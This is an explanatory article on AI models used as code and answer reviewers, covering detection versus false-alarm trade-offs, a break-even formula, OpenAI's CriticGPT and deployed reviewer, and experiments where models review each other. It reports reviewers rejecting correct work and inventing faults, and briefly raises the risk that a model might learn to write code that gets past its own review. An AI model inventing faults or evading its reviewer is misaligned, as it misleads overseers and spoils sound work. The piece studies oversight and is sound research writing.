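# When a more capable reviewer makes oversight worse

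## How adding a reviewer can lower accuracy

AI review is the use of an AI model to check software, mathematical proofs, exam answers, research papers or other finished work by a person or another model. The reviewing model may write criticisms (a critic), give a grade (a judge) or decide whether the work is correct (a verifier). Developers often pick a strong, expensive model for the job. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces that habit to an assumption that a model better at solving a problem will also be better at checking solutions to it. The assumption often holds, but a strong model can also report faults that do not exist. If someone then changes sound work to fix these supposed faults, the result can be less accurate than it was before the review.

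The main reason for using AI reviewers is volume, and the clearest example is software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code reviewer, write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. By October 2025 their reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code project) a day from outside the company. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year and that many changes were skimmed rather than read properly. AI now often both writes and reviews the code, a pattern that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call closed-loop AI review in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 59% of AI-written pull requests with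 any recorded review in popular repositories had only AI reviewers, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment.

### Four arrangements

How much harm a reviewer's mistake does depends on what happens to the verdict.

A reviewer has the least power when it only advises a person. Anthropic's tool comments on nearly every pull request at the company, but only an engineer can approve one. A mistaken criticism then damages the work only if someone acts on it, so the harm depends largely on uptake, the share of criticisms that people act on. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

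A reviewer can also accept or reject work. Meta's RADAR system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), combines fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer, and can let low-risk changes into the codebase without waiting for a human. In research versions of this setup, rejected work usually goes back to the model that wrote it, with the criticism, for a second attempt.

In a third arrangement, the reviewer rewrites the answer. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied models that draft answers to questions about company filings, check the drafts against the filings, and then revise. The revision can damage correct content next to the error it fixes. The check can also test the wrong thing. One draft had swapped two figures between columns, and a generic check confirmed only that both numbers appeared in the filing, so the swap remained.

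Finally, developers can use the reviewer's scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely, so a checking error shapes every later answer the model gives. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random scoring errors mostly slow learning down, while wrongly accepted answers that a model can learn to produce on demand may ruin the training, even if they are rare at the start. Trębacz and colleagues accordingly let a training checker be over-sensitive, but they tune the reviewer that engineers use to avoid false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

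### Misses, false alarms and confabulation

A reviewer can err by passing a faulty item or by flagging a sound one. Its detection rate is the share of faulty items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that point to real faults, which indicates how far to trust a particular flag. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate of error, the share of all items that are faulty.

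These numbers are easy to confuse. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This is fairly weak evidence of precision, because bad comments that engineers ignore without marking aren't counted as incorrect, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses. Terminology in research papers adds to the confusion. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) treats acceptance as the "positive" result, so its false positive is a missed fault, whereas most programmers would use the phrase for a false alarm.

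Some false alarms come from a strict reading of an ambiguous task, and others are confabulations. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, defines confabulation as false content that a system presents with confidence, including output that diverges from material the user supplied. An invented bug is usually of this last kind, because the reviewer reports something that is not in the code it was given. "Hallucination" is the more common word, but some commenters on NIST's text objected that it attributes human characteristics to machines.

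### Why models report things that are not there

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation, which has one part for each of the two stages of training.

During pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three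 times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 90%.

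The argument extends easily to reviewing, though Kalai and colleagues' proofs do not cover that case. Asking a reviewer to find the faults implies that there are some, and answering "none" looks a lot like leaving the answer blank.

Experiments with changed prompts fit this reading. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correct solutions to short programming problems and asked whether each met its specification. The model wrongly rejected 26.2% of them when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when asked for both an explanation and a fix. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation did not lead the model to reject the code. Apparently, the request for an explanation and a fix was enough to increase rejections.

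Across the five models in the study, nearly half the reasons for rejecting correct code were broad claims of faulty logic, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% cited requirements that weren't in the task. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts also cut its acceptance of buggy code from 2.4% to zero, which suggests it had become stricter but no better at telling correct code from buggy code. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, rejected correct code slightly less often when it had to explain its verdicts. All five models are old by late-2026 standards.

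A newer test shows how far the best models have improved. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct student solutions to problems about the forces in bar frameworks. The simulated student insisted that the work was wrong and asked, "Where's the mistake?" On problems they had solved correctly themselves, models rejected the student's work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. AI reviewers therefore don't inevitably invent faults. The experiment didn't include a calmer version of the question for correct work, so it can't separate the effect of the student's pressure from a general tendency to doubt.

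### The break-even condition

Whether false alarms outweigh real catches is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the base rate of error, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When the reviewer flags a wrong answer, let r be the chance that a repair follows. When it flags a sound answer, let d be the chance that somebody spoils it. Review removes errors from a share p·h·r of all items and adds errors to a share (1−p)·f·d. It helps only if

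p·h·r > (1−p)·f·d

Because of the factor (1−p), review is more likely to lower accuracy when most of the work is already sound. If 95% of the items are sound, a reviewer has nineteen times as many opportunities to raise a false alarm as to catch a real error.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A simple check detects 50% of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound ones. A stronger reviewer detects 80% but raises a false alarm on 10%. Assume every flagged answer is changed, which corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was sound. The simple check misses 25 errors and creates about 10, leaving about 35. The stronger reviewer misses only 10 but creates 95, leaving 105, more than twice as many as before the review.

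With the same invented rates and different base rates of error, the ranking changes:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 before review | Left after the simple check | Left after the stronger reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 105 |
| 150 | 84 | 115 |
| 300 | 157 | 130 |

The stronger reviewer is better than no review only when more than about 11% of the answers are wrong, and better than the simple check only above about 23%. A useful reviewer can therefore become harmful without changing, because the model whose work it checks has improved. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers have more trouble detecting the errors of strong models than those of weak ones, which makes the problem worse because h tends to fall along with p.

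Assuming that every false alarm spoils an answer is pessimistic. If only one in ten does, the stronger reviewer in the first row leaves about 20 errors, compared with about 26 for the simple check. Final accuracy can therefore fail to reveal a bad reviewer when few of its false alarms lead to changed answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) recorded 18 cases in which a model reviewing its own answers wrongly rejected one. The model kept its answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three.

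*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition and compares it with data. Its verifier looks up chemical claims in reference databases. Models got 22% of molecular formulas wrong. The verifier caught 82% of those errors, and 97% of the caught errors were right after correction. Ignoring false alarms, the formula predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%, against 4% in the experiment. Polat and colleagues also point out that where a model already makes almost no errors, the gain term vanishes, so correction can only lower accuracy. When models criticised their own answers about formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) without a database, they corrected 35 wrong answers and made 55 right answers wrong.

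Guo and colleagues use a coarser version with two rates: the share of missing content that a rewrite recovers and the share of correct content that it damages. Generic check-and-revise recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. These averages imply that it improves a draft only when the draft gets more than about 45% of the required content wrong. Their own method first estimates whether a draft needs repair and then restricts what the model may edit. It recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, which lowers the threshold to about 13%.

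The condition is only about errors. A false alarm takes someone's time even when it doesn't spoil an answer, so Trębacz and colleagues judge each comment by the expected saving if it is right, minus the effort of checking it and the expected harm if it is wrong. The condition also doesn't apply directly to training, where the score changes the model rather than the answer being checked.

### Worse than what?

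Lu and colleagues compare a verifier with no review at all, using a quantity they call verifier gain. This is the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts, minus the share among all the answers. The first share alone can make a verifier look better than it is. If a model is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate by that measure, but its gain is zero.

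A second baseline is a simpler check, such as a test suite, a database lookup or a small model. Review by a strong model can be better than no review but worse than one of these checks, as the middle row of the table shows. Zhou and colleagues found that when the answers came from strong models, or when the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

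The third baseline is the stronger model doing the task alone. In another invented example, a weak model gets 70% of questions right, a strong model's review raises this to 85%, and the strong model would have scored 95% by itself. The review improves on the weak model's answers but still leaves accuracy ten points below what the strong model would have achieved alone. The usual defence of review is that checking can take less computation than producing. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, although its detection rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as they cut the reviewer's computation.

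### Solving a task and reviewing it

The reviewer's own score on the task is not part of the break-even condition, so it matters only through its effect on h, f and the quality of the repairs. That effect is uneven. Zhou and colleagues found that verifying skill rose steadily with solving skill on problems of medium difficulty, changed little with it on easy problems, and showed a threshold effect on hard ones. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports mismatches between the two skills on individual problems. A model solved some problems correctly but then misplaced the first error in someone else's solution, and it failed to solve others but correctly judged a given solution to be free of errors.

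A reviewer's effect also depends on whose work it reviews. Lu and colleagues compared 21 models as verifiers and found that better solvers were generally more accurate. But the better solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a model of the same family, perhaps because such models tend to make the same mistakes. Self-review gave them no larger gains than it gave weaker solvers.

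## OpenAI's code critic: bugs found and bugs invented

In 2024 OpenAI measured the trade-off between finding real bugs and inventing false ones when a model called CriticGPT reviews code. The company had tuned ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores its answers using comparisons made by paid contractors. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* says OpenAI added a critic because ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler and harder for contractors to spot as it improved. CriticGPT, which is based on GPT-4, reads a question and ChatGPT's code, quotes pieces of the code and comments on each.

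In one published example, CriticGPT made both useful and dubious comments. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called /safedir, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT found a real security hole, which is that a directory with a name that starts the same way would pass the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't ask for anything more. The researchers acknowledge that some of these comments overstate minor issues. Their ratings distinguish nitpicks (small, unhelpful complaints) from invented bugs.

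### Training on planted bugs

Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Each contractor then compared several critiques of the code they had altered, rating each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly contractors would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that score well with the reward model.

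Planting the bugs made the comparisons more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code was better, but they agreed more often when they had a known bug to look for. The critic did much worse when the researchers left the code with planted bugs out of its training.

The drawback is that planted bugs aren't typical. They were more severe and harder to catch than the bugs contractors had found in ordinary ChatGPT code, and CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on code that describes computer chips, reports that artificial bugs concealed how often the reviewers missed real ones.

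Larger models also missed fewer planted bugs, but training a model as a critic achieved the same improvement with much less computation. By a rough extrapolation, a model without that training would need about 30 times the pretraining computation to match CriticGPT on planted bugs.

### One setting for more criticisms

The trained critic was cautious. On natural bugs its comments were more precise than ChatGPT's, but it could cover fewer of the problems. The researchers therefore added a search procedure, force sampling beam search, which makes the critic write more comments and then chooses among the resulting critiques. It has four steps:

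1. The program inserts the marker that opens a code quotation, so the critic has to pick a piece of code and criticise it. It samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending of each, inserts the opening marker again to force another criticism, and samples four continuations of each.
4. After four rounds there are 28 candidates: four from the first round and eight from each later one. The program picks the candidate with the highest value of

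reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages

The number m controls the trade-off, because each comment adds m to a critique's total score. In a made-up example, one candidate makes two comments and has a reward score of 1.0, while another makes five comments and scores only 0.4 because some of them look doubtful. With m at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With m at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. The researchers tried four values of m, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments.

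Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. Changing m to reduce missed bugs therefore increases invented ones, and vice versa. Training could reduce both. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and a higher detection rate on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. Adding the same search and reward model to ChatGPT helped it cover more problems, but its critiques never became very precise.

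The researchers did not know which value of m was best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of contractor ratings at each value and training on it, which was too expensive. They knew that raising m increased both detection and false claims. But the break-even condition also depends on how often a real catch would improve a contractor's rating and how often a false claim would make it worse, which they did not know.

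### People, the critic and the two together

On code with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human-written one in 62.8% of comparisons. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement is from a different comparison, CriticGPT against ChatGPT (62.7%). Contractors preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone in 60.4% of comparisons. The models caught more planted bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

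The researchers show the rates of invented bugs and nitpicks in a bar chart without printing the values, but they describe the order. People alone had by far the lowest rates. CriticGPT's rates, which the researchers call "still quite high", were much higher than people's but well below ChatGPT's. People working with CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked less than CriticGPT alone but more than people without it. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and their critiques were substantially more complete than those of unaided people.

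Contractors using the critic probably did better than the critic alone because they could check a comment against the code and drop it if it was wrong, while the search procedure relies only on the reward model's prediction. Adding a person gave a better balance between completeness and invented bugs than any setting of m did for the model alone. But contractors evidently didn't remove every false comment, so they both found and invented more bugs with the critic's help than without it.

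These rates are weaker evidence of precision than they might appear. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes the study's results as preferences or per-critique comparisons, and raters recorded whether a critique contained at least one fake problem. Longer critiques are more likely to contain one even if their individual comments are equally reliable. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being invented, 19% of two-comment critiques will contain at least one invented comment, compared with 41% of five-comment critiques.

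The ratings are also uncertain. Contractors agreed less about the other qualities of a critique, such as whether it contained nitpicks, than about whether it had caught the planted bug. Maja Trębacz, who devised the search procedure and later worked on OpenAI's deployed reviewer, recalled in a talk about the later system that several comments on code from earlier projects had seemed wrong at first. It became clear that the reviewer was right only after an hour of close work. Some "invented" bugs in the 2024 ratings may therefore have been real.

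### Critiques and final decisions

The main tests used code with a known bug, so they don't show how often CriticGPT would raise a false alarm on sound code. The nearest evidence comes from ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large number of these. When it reported a problem, contractors re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

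CriticGPT found hundreds of errors this way, which is a success given how scarce errors were in the material. But only 24% of its reports led to a substantially lower rating. Some of the rest were probably true but minor. The 24% could also be too high, because contractors read the critique before deciding and may have believed some false reports. OpenAI admits in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

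The researchers also ran several experiments that directly measured whether critiques led people to the right verdict, and the results were broadly negative. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the comparison was lopsided because they had sampled many solutions to get these pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a critic that does well on planted bugs will help people judge difficult code.

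The researchers also did not test whether ChatGPT wrote better code after training on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases. So the study is good evidence that a trained critic helps people write more complete critiques, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the code ChatGPT ends up writing.

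### The reviewer OpenAI deployed

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not look at other files. Trębacz and colleagues, in their 2025 account of OpenAI's deployed code reviewer, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and not suitable for practical use. The deployed reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. When they gave these abilities to GPT-5, a general model, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

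Better context eased the trade-off between detection and precision but did not remove it. The team can still adjust the balance, now by changing the reviewer's instructions, which range from reporting only critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. They chose to give up some detection for precision because an engineer can switch off a noisy reviewer, whereas CriticGPT's contractors were paid to read every critique.

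Deployment also provides measures that the 2024 study lacked. More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and after 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures measure how people responded to the comments, and an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

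The comparison matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might learn to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on AI-written code. But the rates offer limited reassurance, because a bug the reviewer misses produces no comment and so cannot lower the share of comments that authors act on.

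The most direct evidence about the final code is that fewer changes needed a bug fix after being merged (added to the main codebase). Trębacz and colleagues give no figure or control group for this, so other improvements in OpenAI's coding tools could explain some of the drop. They also warn about over-reliance, and in the talk Trębacz said some people had already begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe.

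By July 2026 OpenAI was promoting a way for each project to write its own review rules, such as which interfaces a change must not break. These rules might reduce false alarms caused by misunderstanding what a developer intended. Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blog posts, reports that the number of changes proposed at OpenAI each week had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, but it gives no accuracy figures.

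### Detection, invention and the right reason

Later tests by other groups show that the two kinds of error still need separate measurement. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) took bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced them to the changes that introduced them, and used those changes as 1,800 review tasks. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards, counting only its top five comments. These are strong results on real bugs. The five-comment limit stops a reviewer from succeeding by listing every possible bug, but a reviewer could still catch the real bug in one comment and be wrong in the other four.

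*RTLReviewBench* found that AI reviewers of chip-design code rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. The most effective remedy in that test was to have the model give its reasoning before its verdict, whereas Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict first.

Another remedy is to filter the comments before developers see them. *HalluJudge* (2026) uses a model to check whether a review comment fits the code it refers to, which contractors did themselves when they worked with CriticGPT. On projects at the software company Atlassian, the model reached a precision and a detection rate of 0.85. That would spare developers many invented comments, but the filter can still let a false comment through or discard a useful one.

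A reviewer can also reject faulty work for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests the verdict and the explanation separately. It contains correct and flawed answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. For most of the material, a model must first classify an answer as correct or flawed. If the answer is flawed, a second model checks whether the error the first model identified matches the one the experts found. One part of the coding data contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its flaw, and the model must explain the argument's mistake.

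The performance of the eight models tested, all released in 2024 or 2025, varied by model and by subject. On the medicine, science and mathematics sets, OpenAI's o3 was consistently a slightly better critic than the smaller o4-mini, as was Claude Opus 4 than the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because results varied by subject, a critic's good record on code is weak evidence of how it will do on medical reasoning. When a critic correctly rejects a program but invents the reason, a developer who trusts the explanation may rewrite a sound part of the program and leave the bug in place.

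## Language models reviewing each other's answers

OpenAI's contractors could discard a critic's false comments. When models both write and review the answers, no person filters the criticism, so a mistaken comment can carry over into the final result. Tanveer measured the damage by giving one model's answers to three reviewers and tracking what happened after each rejection. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, had pairs of models review each other's answers and compared the results with what the better model in each pair achieved alone. The main problem Tanveer found was false alarms, while Zhang and Shrestha found reviewers that copied other models' mistakes.

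### Three reviewers for the same 100 answers

Tanveer had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. It got 52 right. A reviewer then read each problem and solution, without seeing the correct answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written criticism. After a rejection, Gemini read the criticism and revised its solution once. A program graded the final answers. Every reviewer saw the same 100 solutions, so none benefited from a luckier set of first attempts.

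The reviewers were Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model that can solve almost none of these problems. Tanveer classified each rejection by what happened to the answer afterwards:

| Reviewer | Rejections | Wrong answer made right | Right answer made wrong | Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | Wrong answer kept | Right answer kept | Final score |
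|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 59 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 9 | 15 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught 85% of its own errors but also rejected 35% of its right answers, while gpt-oss-20b caught 56% of the errors and rejected 2% of the right answers. Of Gemini's rejections, 69% were correct, compared with 96% of gpt-oss-20b's. Although it caught fewer errors, gpt-oss-20b raised the score by 12 points. Self-review raised it by six, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Llama changed no answers and doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used on each problem.

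Gemini's high detection rate was of little use because it failed to correct most of the errors it caught. Of the 35 answers it changed after reviewing itself, 26 ended up wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found the same pattern across 14 combinations of model, test and method, with between 53% and 94% of changed answers wrong. However, replacing one wrong answer with another wastes computation without lowering the score. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition problems, accuracy rose by 8.5 points even though 84% of their changed answers were wrong.

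### Why self-review looked safe

Self-review appeared safe because Gemini kept its original answer after 15 of its 18 false rejections, so only three right answers became wrong. Each problem has one correct number, so any change to a right answer makes it wrong. In the break-even condition, the chance that a false rejection turns a right answer into a wrong one is therefore about one in six.

If Gemini had followed all 18 false rejections, its score would have been 43, nine points lower than the 52 it scored with no review. A model that followed rejections more often might also have corrected more of its wrong answers, but Gemini left only nine of the errors it caught unchanged, and correcting all nine would have brought the score back only to 52.

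Some of the criticisms were confabulations. Gemini rejected a correct answer of 17, arguing that some of the circles in the problem must coincide, and changed it to 7. On a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, it cited a formula without justifying it. The formula gives 42, but the right answer is 38. Llama made the opposite mistake, praising a solution for correctly arriving at 6 when the answer was 133. Tanveer chose these examples because they were clear, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

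Oversight can also fail when correct criticism doesn't change the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two ways of organising a team of models on 4,181 competition problems. In one, a dedicated reviewer advised the others, and 86% of its warnings pointed to real errors. In the other, all the models shared their criticisms, and only 64% of warnings were right. The team with the dedicated reviewer still did worse, because its correct criticisms were much less likely to change the answer.

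Tanveer calls the experiment a pilot, and some of the numbers are uncertain. Because the provider of gpt-oss-20b limited tokens per minute, Tanveer showed every reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A reviewer that can't see the earlier steps may doubt a sound conclusion, so the missing text could explain some of Gemini's false alarms, although gpt-oss-20b saw the same shortened solutions and raised only one. Tanveer also counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that broke off without a readable verdict as acceptances. Tanveer points out that this can only have lowered its detection rate, but it can also only have lowered its false-alarm rate. The difference in final score between self-review and gpt-oss-20b's review is not statistically significant. The difference in false alarms is much better supported, since Gemini wrongly rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b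 accepted, and gpt-oss-20b rejected none that Gemini accepted.

The same Gemini model has also done well at self-review. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revisit their own answers without outside help. On logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 61% to 83% and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, it improved from 16.5% to 23.5%. It changed just over half of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it started with so many wrong answers that its corrections outnumbered these losses. The success of self-review seems to depend heavily on whether the model can check the answer and how many errors it starts with.

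### Gain over the stronger model

Tanveer compared review with no review. Zhang and Shrestha argue that this comparison overstates the reviewer's contribution when the reviewer is the better model. They tested 48 pairs from 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One model, the generator, answered a question. The other, the reviewer, read the question and the full answer, with a warning that the answer might be wrong, and wrote the final answer itself. The models in each pair then swapped roles, giving 96 review directions. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, coding and reasoning, and a program could grade the answers.

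They use two measures:

gain over the generator = accuracy after review − accuracy of the generator alone

gain over the stronger model = accuracy after review − accuracy of the better of the two models alone

Lu and colleagues' verifier gain is of the first kind, since it is measured against the model that wrote the answers. One measure can show a gain while the other shows a loss. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B alone got 41% right and Qwen3-8B alone got 81%. When Qwen reviewed Llama's answers, accuracy was about 74%, which is 33.2 points higher than Llama alone but 6.4 points lower than Qwen alone.

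Zhang and Shrestha call the first kind of improvement "capability transfer", because the reviewer supplies answers it could have given without reading the other model's. They reserve "verification" for accuracy higher than either model reaches alone. Only 9 of the 96 directions met that standard by beating the stronger model.

When the stronger model reviewed, the final answers scored on average 7.6 points higher than the generator's and 3.1 points lower than the reviewer's own. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions that the reviewer could answer by itself. The labels depend only on outcomes, so a right answer counts as transfer if the reviewer also gets that question right alone, even if it reached the answer by carefully checking the generator's work.

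When the weaker model reviewed, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average, and in 22 of the 48 directions it ended significantly below the generator's own. The worst case mentioned is Llama-3.2-3B reviewing Qwen3-8B's code, which lowered accuracy by 12 points. But eight of the nine successes were also weaker models reviewing stronger ones, mostly with a gap of seven points or less. These reviewers overturned correct answers less often than reviewers in equally close pairs where review did harm. On questions that only the generator had right, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the successful pairs and 72% in the harmful ones. The successful reviewers were no better at contributing right answers of their own.

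### Anchoring

A model can do worse after reading a weaker model's attempt than without it, and one of Zhang and Shrestha's examples shows how. The question asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes do, and 31 is the largest prime whose square is below 1,000, so the answer is 11, the number of primes up to 31.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only as far as 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, included 31 and answered 11. When Qwen reviewed Llama's solution, it corrected the reasoning, writing that it needed the primes less than or equal to 31, but it copied Llama's mistake of ending the list at 29 and answered 10.

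Anchoring happens when seeing another model's answer pulls a reviewer away from the right answer it would have given alone. Zhang and Shrestha measured this on questions that only one of the two models could answer. When the stronger model reviewed, the final answer was right 76% of the time if only the generator could answer the question, but 40% of the time if only the reviewer could. When the weaker model reviewed, the figures were 85% and 17%. When reviewers abandoned a right answer of their own, they switched to the generator's wrong answer more than half the time.

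Zhang and Shrestha tested whether a second pass alone makes models drop right answers by giving reviewers their own earlier solutions in place of the generator's, with the same prompt. On the questions that only the reviewer had got right, it kept 467 of 468 right answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 in general knowledge. After reading the other model's wrong answers, it kept 306 and 218. Models may favour their own writing, which would inflate the first pair of figures, but the result rules out the second pass as the main cause of the dropped answers.

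Changing the instructions didn't help. The original prompt told the reviewer to retain a correct solution, so Zhang and Shrestha tried one that told it to solve the problem and commit to an answer before using the proposed solution. Reviewers then kept 55% of these right answers, slightly fewer than the 61% with the original prompt. The proposed solution was already in the input before the reviewer committed to an answer, and when that answer differed from the one the reviewer had given alone, it usually matched the generator's answer.

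*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models abandoned right answers when other models unanimously gave a wrong one much more than they abandoned wrong answers when the others unanimously gave the right one. Asking the models to reason step by step or to reflect before revising did not reliably fix this imbalance.

### Choosing between two independent answers

If the trouble starts when one model reads the other's answer, an alternative is to have each model answer alone. Zhang and Shrestha did this and used a selector to pick one of the two answers. The selector is a small statistical classifier that estimates each answer's chance of being right from features such as its length, whether the two answers agree, and the probability each model gave to the words it wrote.

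The selector takes two model calls, the same as review. It was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one. It was not significantly worse than review in any of the 48 pairs. It also used less computation, 1.9 times that of the stronger model alone compared with 2.6 to 2.8 times for review, because a reviewer has to read the generator's whole answer. If writing a token counts four times as much as reading one, the selector's total is only 11% lower than for review by the stronger model and 2% lower than for review by the weaker one.

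The selector recovered only about 15% of the possible gain, which came from the 7.6% of questions, on average, that only the weaker model got right. It also needed training on questions with known answers. An untrained rule that picked the answer whose words had the higher average log-probability scored 3.7 points below always using the stronger model. An outside model that read and judged both answers did best, at 4.1 points above the stronger model, but it requires a third model call.

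A selector can only choose between the two models' answers. On 2.9% of questions, stronger reviewers found a correct answer that neither model had given, but on another 1.9% they gave a wrong answer when both models had been right.

Choosing among answers can go wrong in the same way as reviewing them. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a verifier could overrule the majority answer among several candidate plans. It fixed 90 wrong majority answers and overturned 175 right ones. Overruling was especially harmful when the majority was large, because large majorities were usually right. When the verifier intervened more selectively, based on the size of the majority, it fixed 38 answers and broke 39. So the advantage Zhang and Shrestha found for a selector trained on the task may not extend to a general model asked to pick the best answer.

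### False alarms and deference

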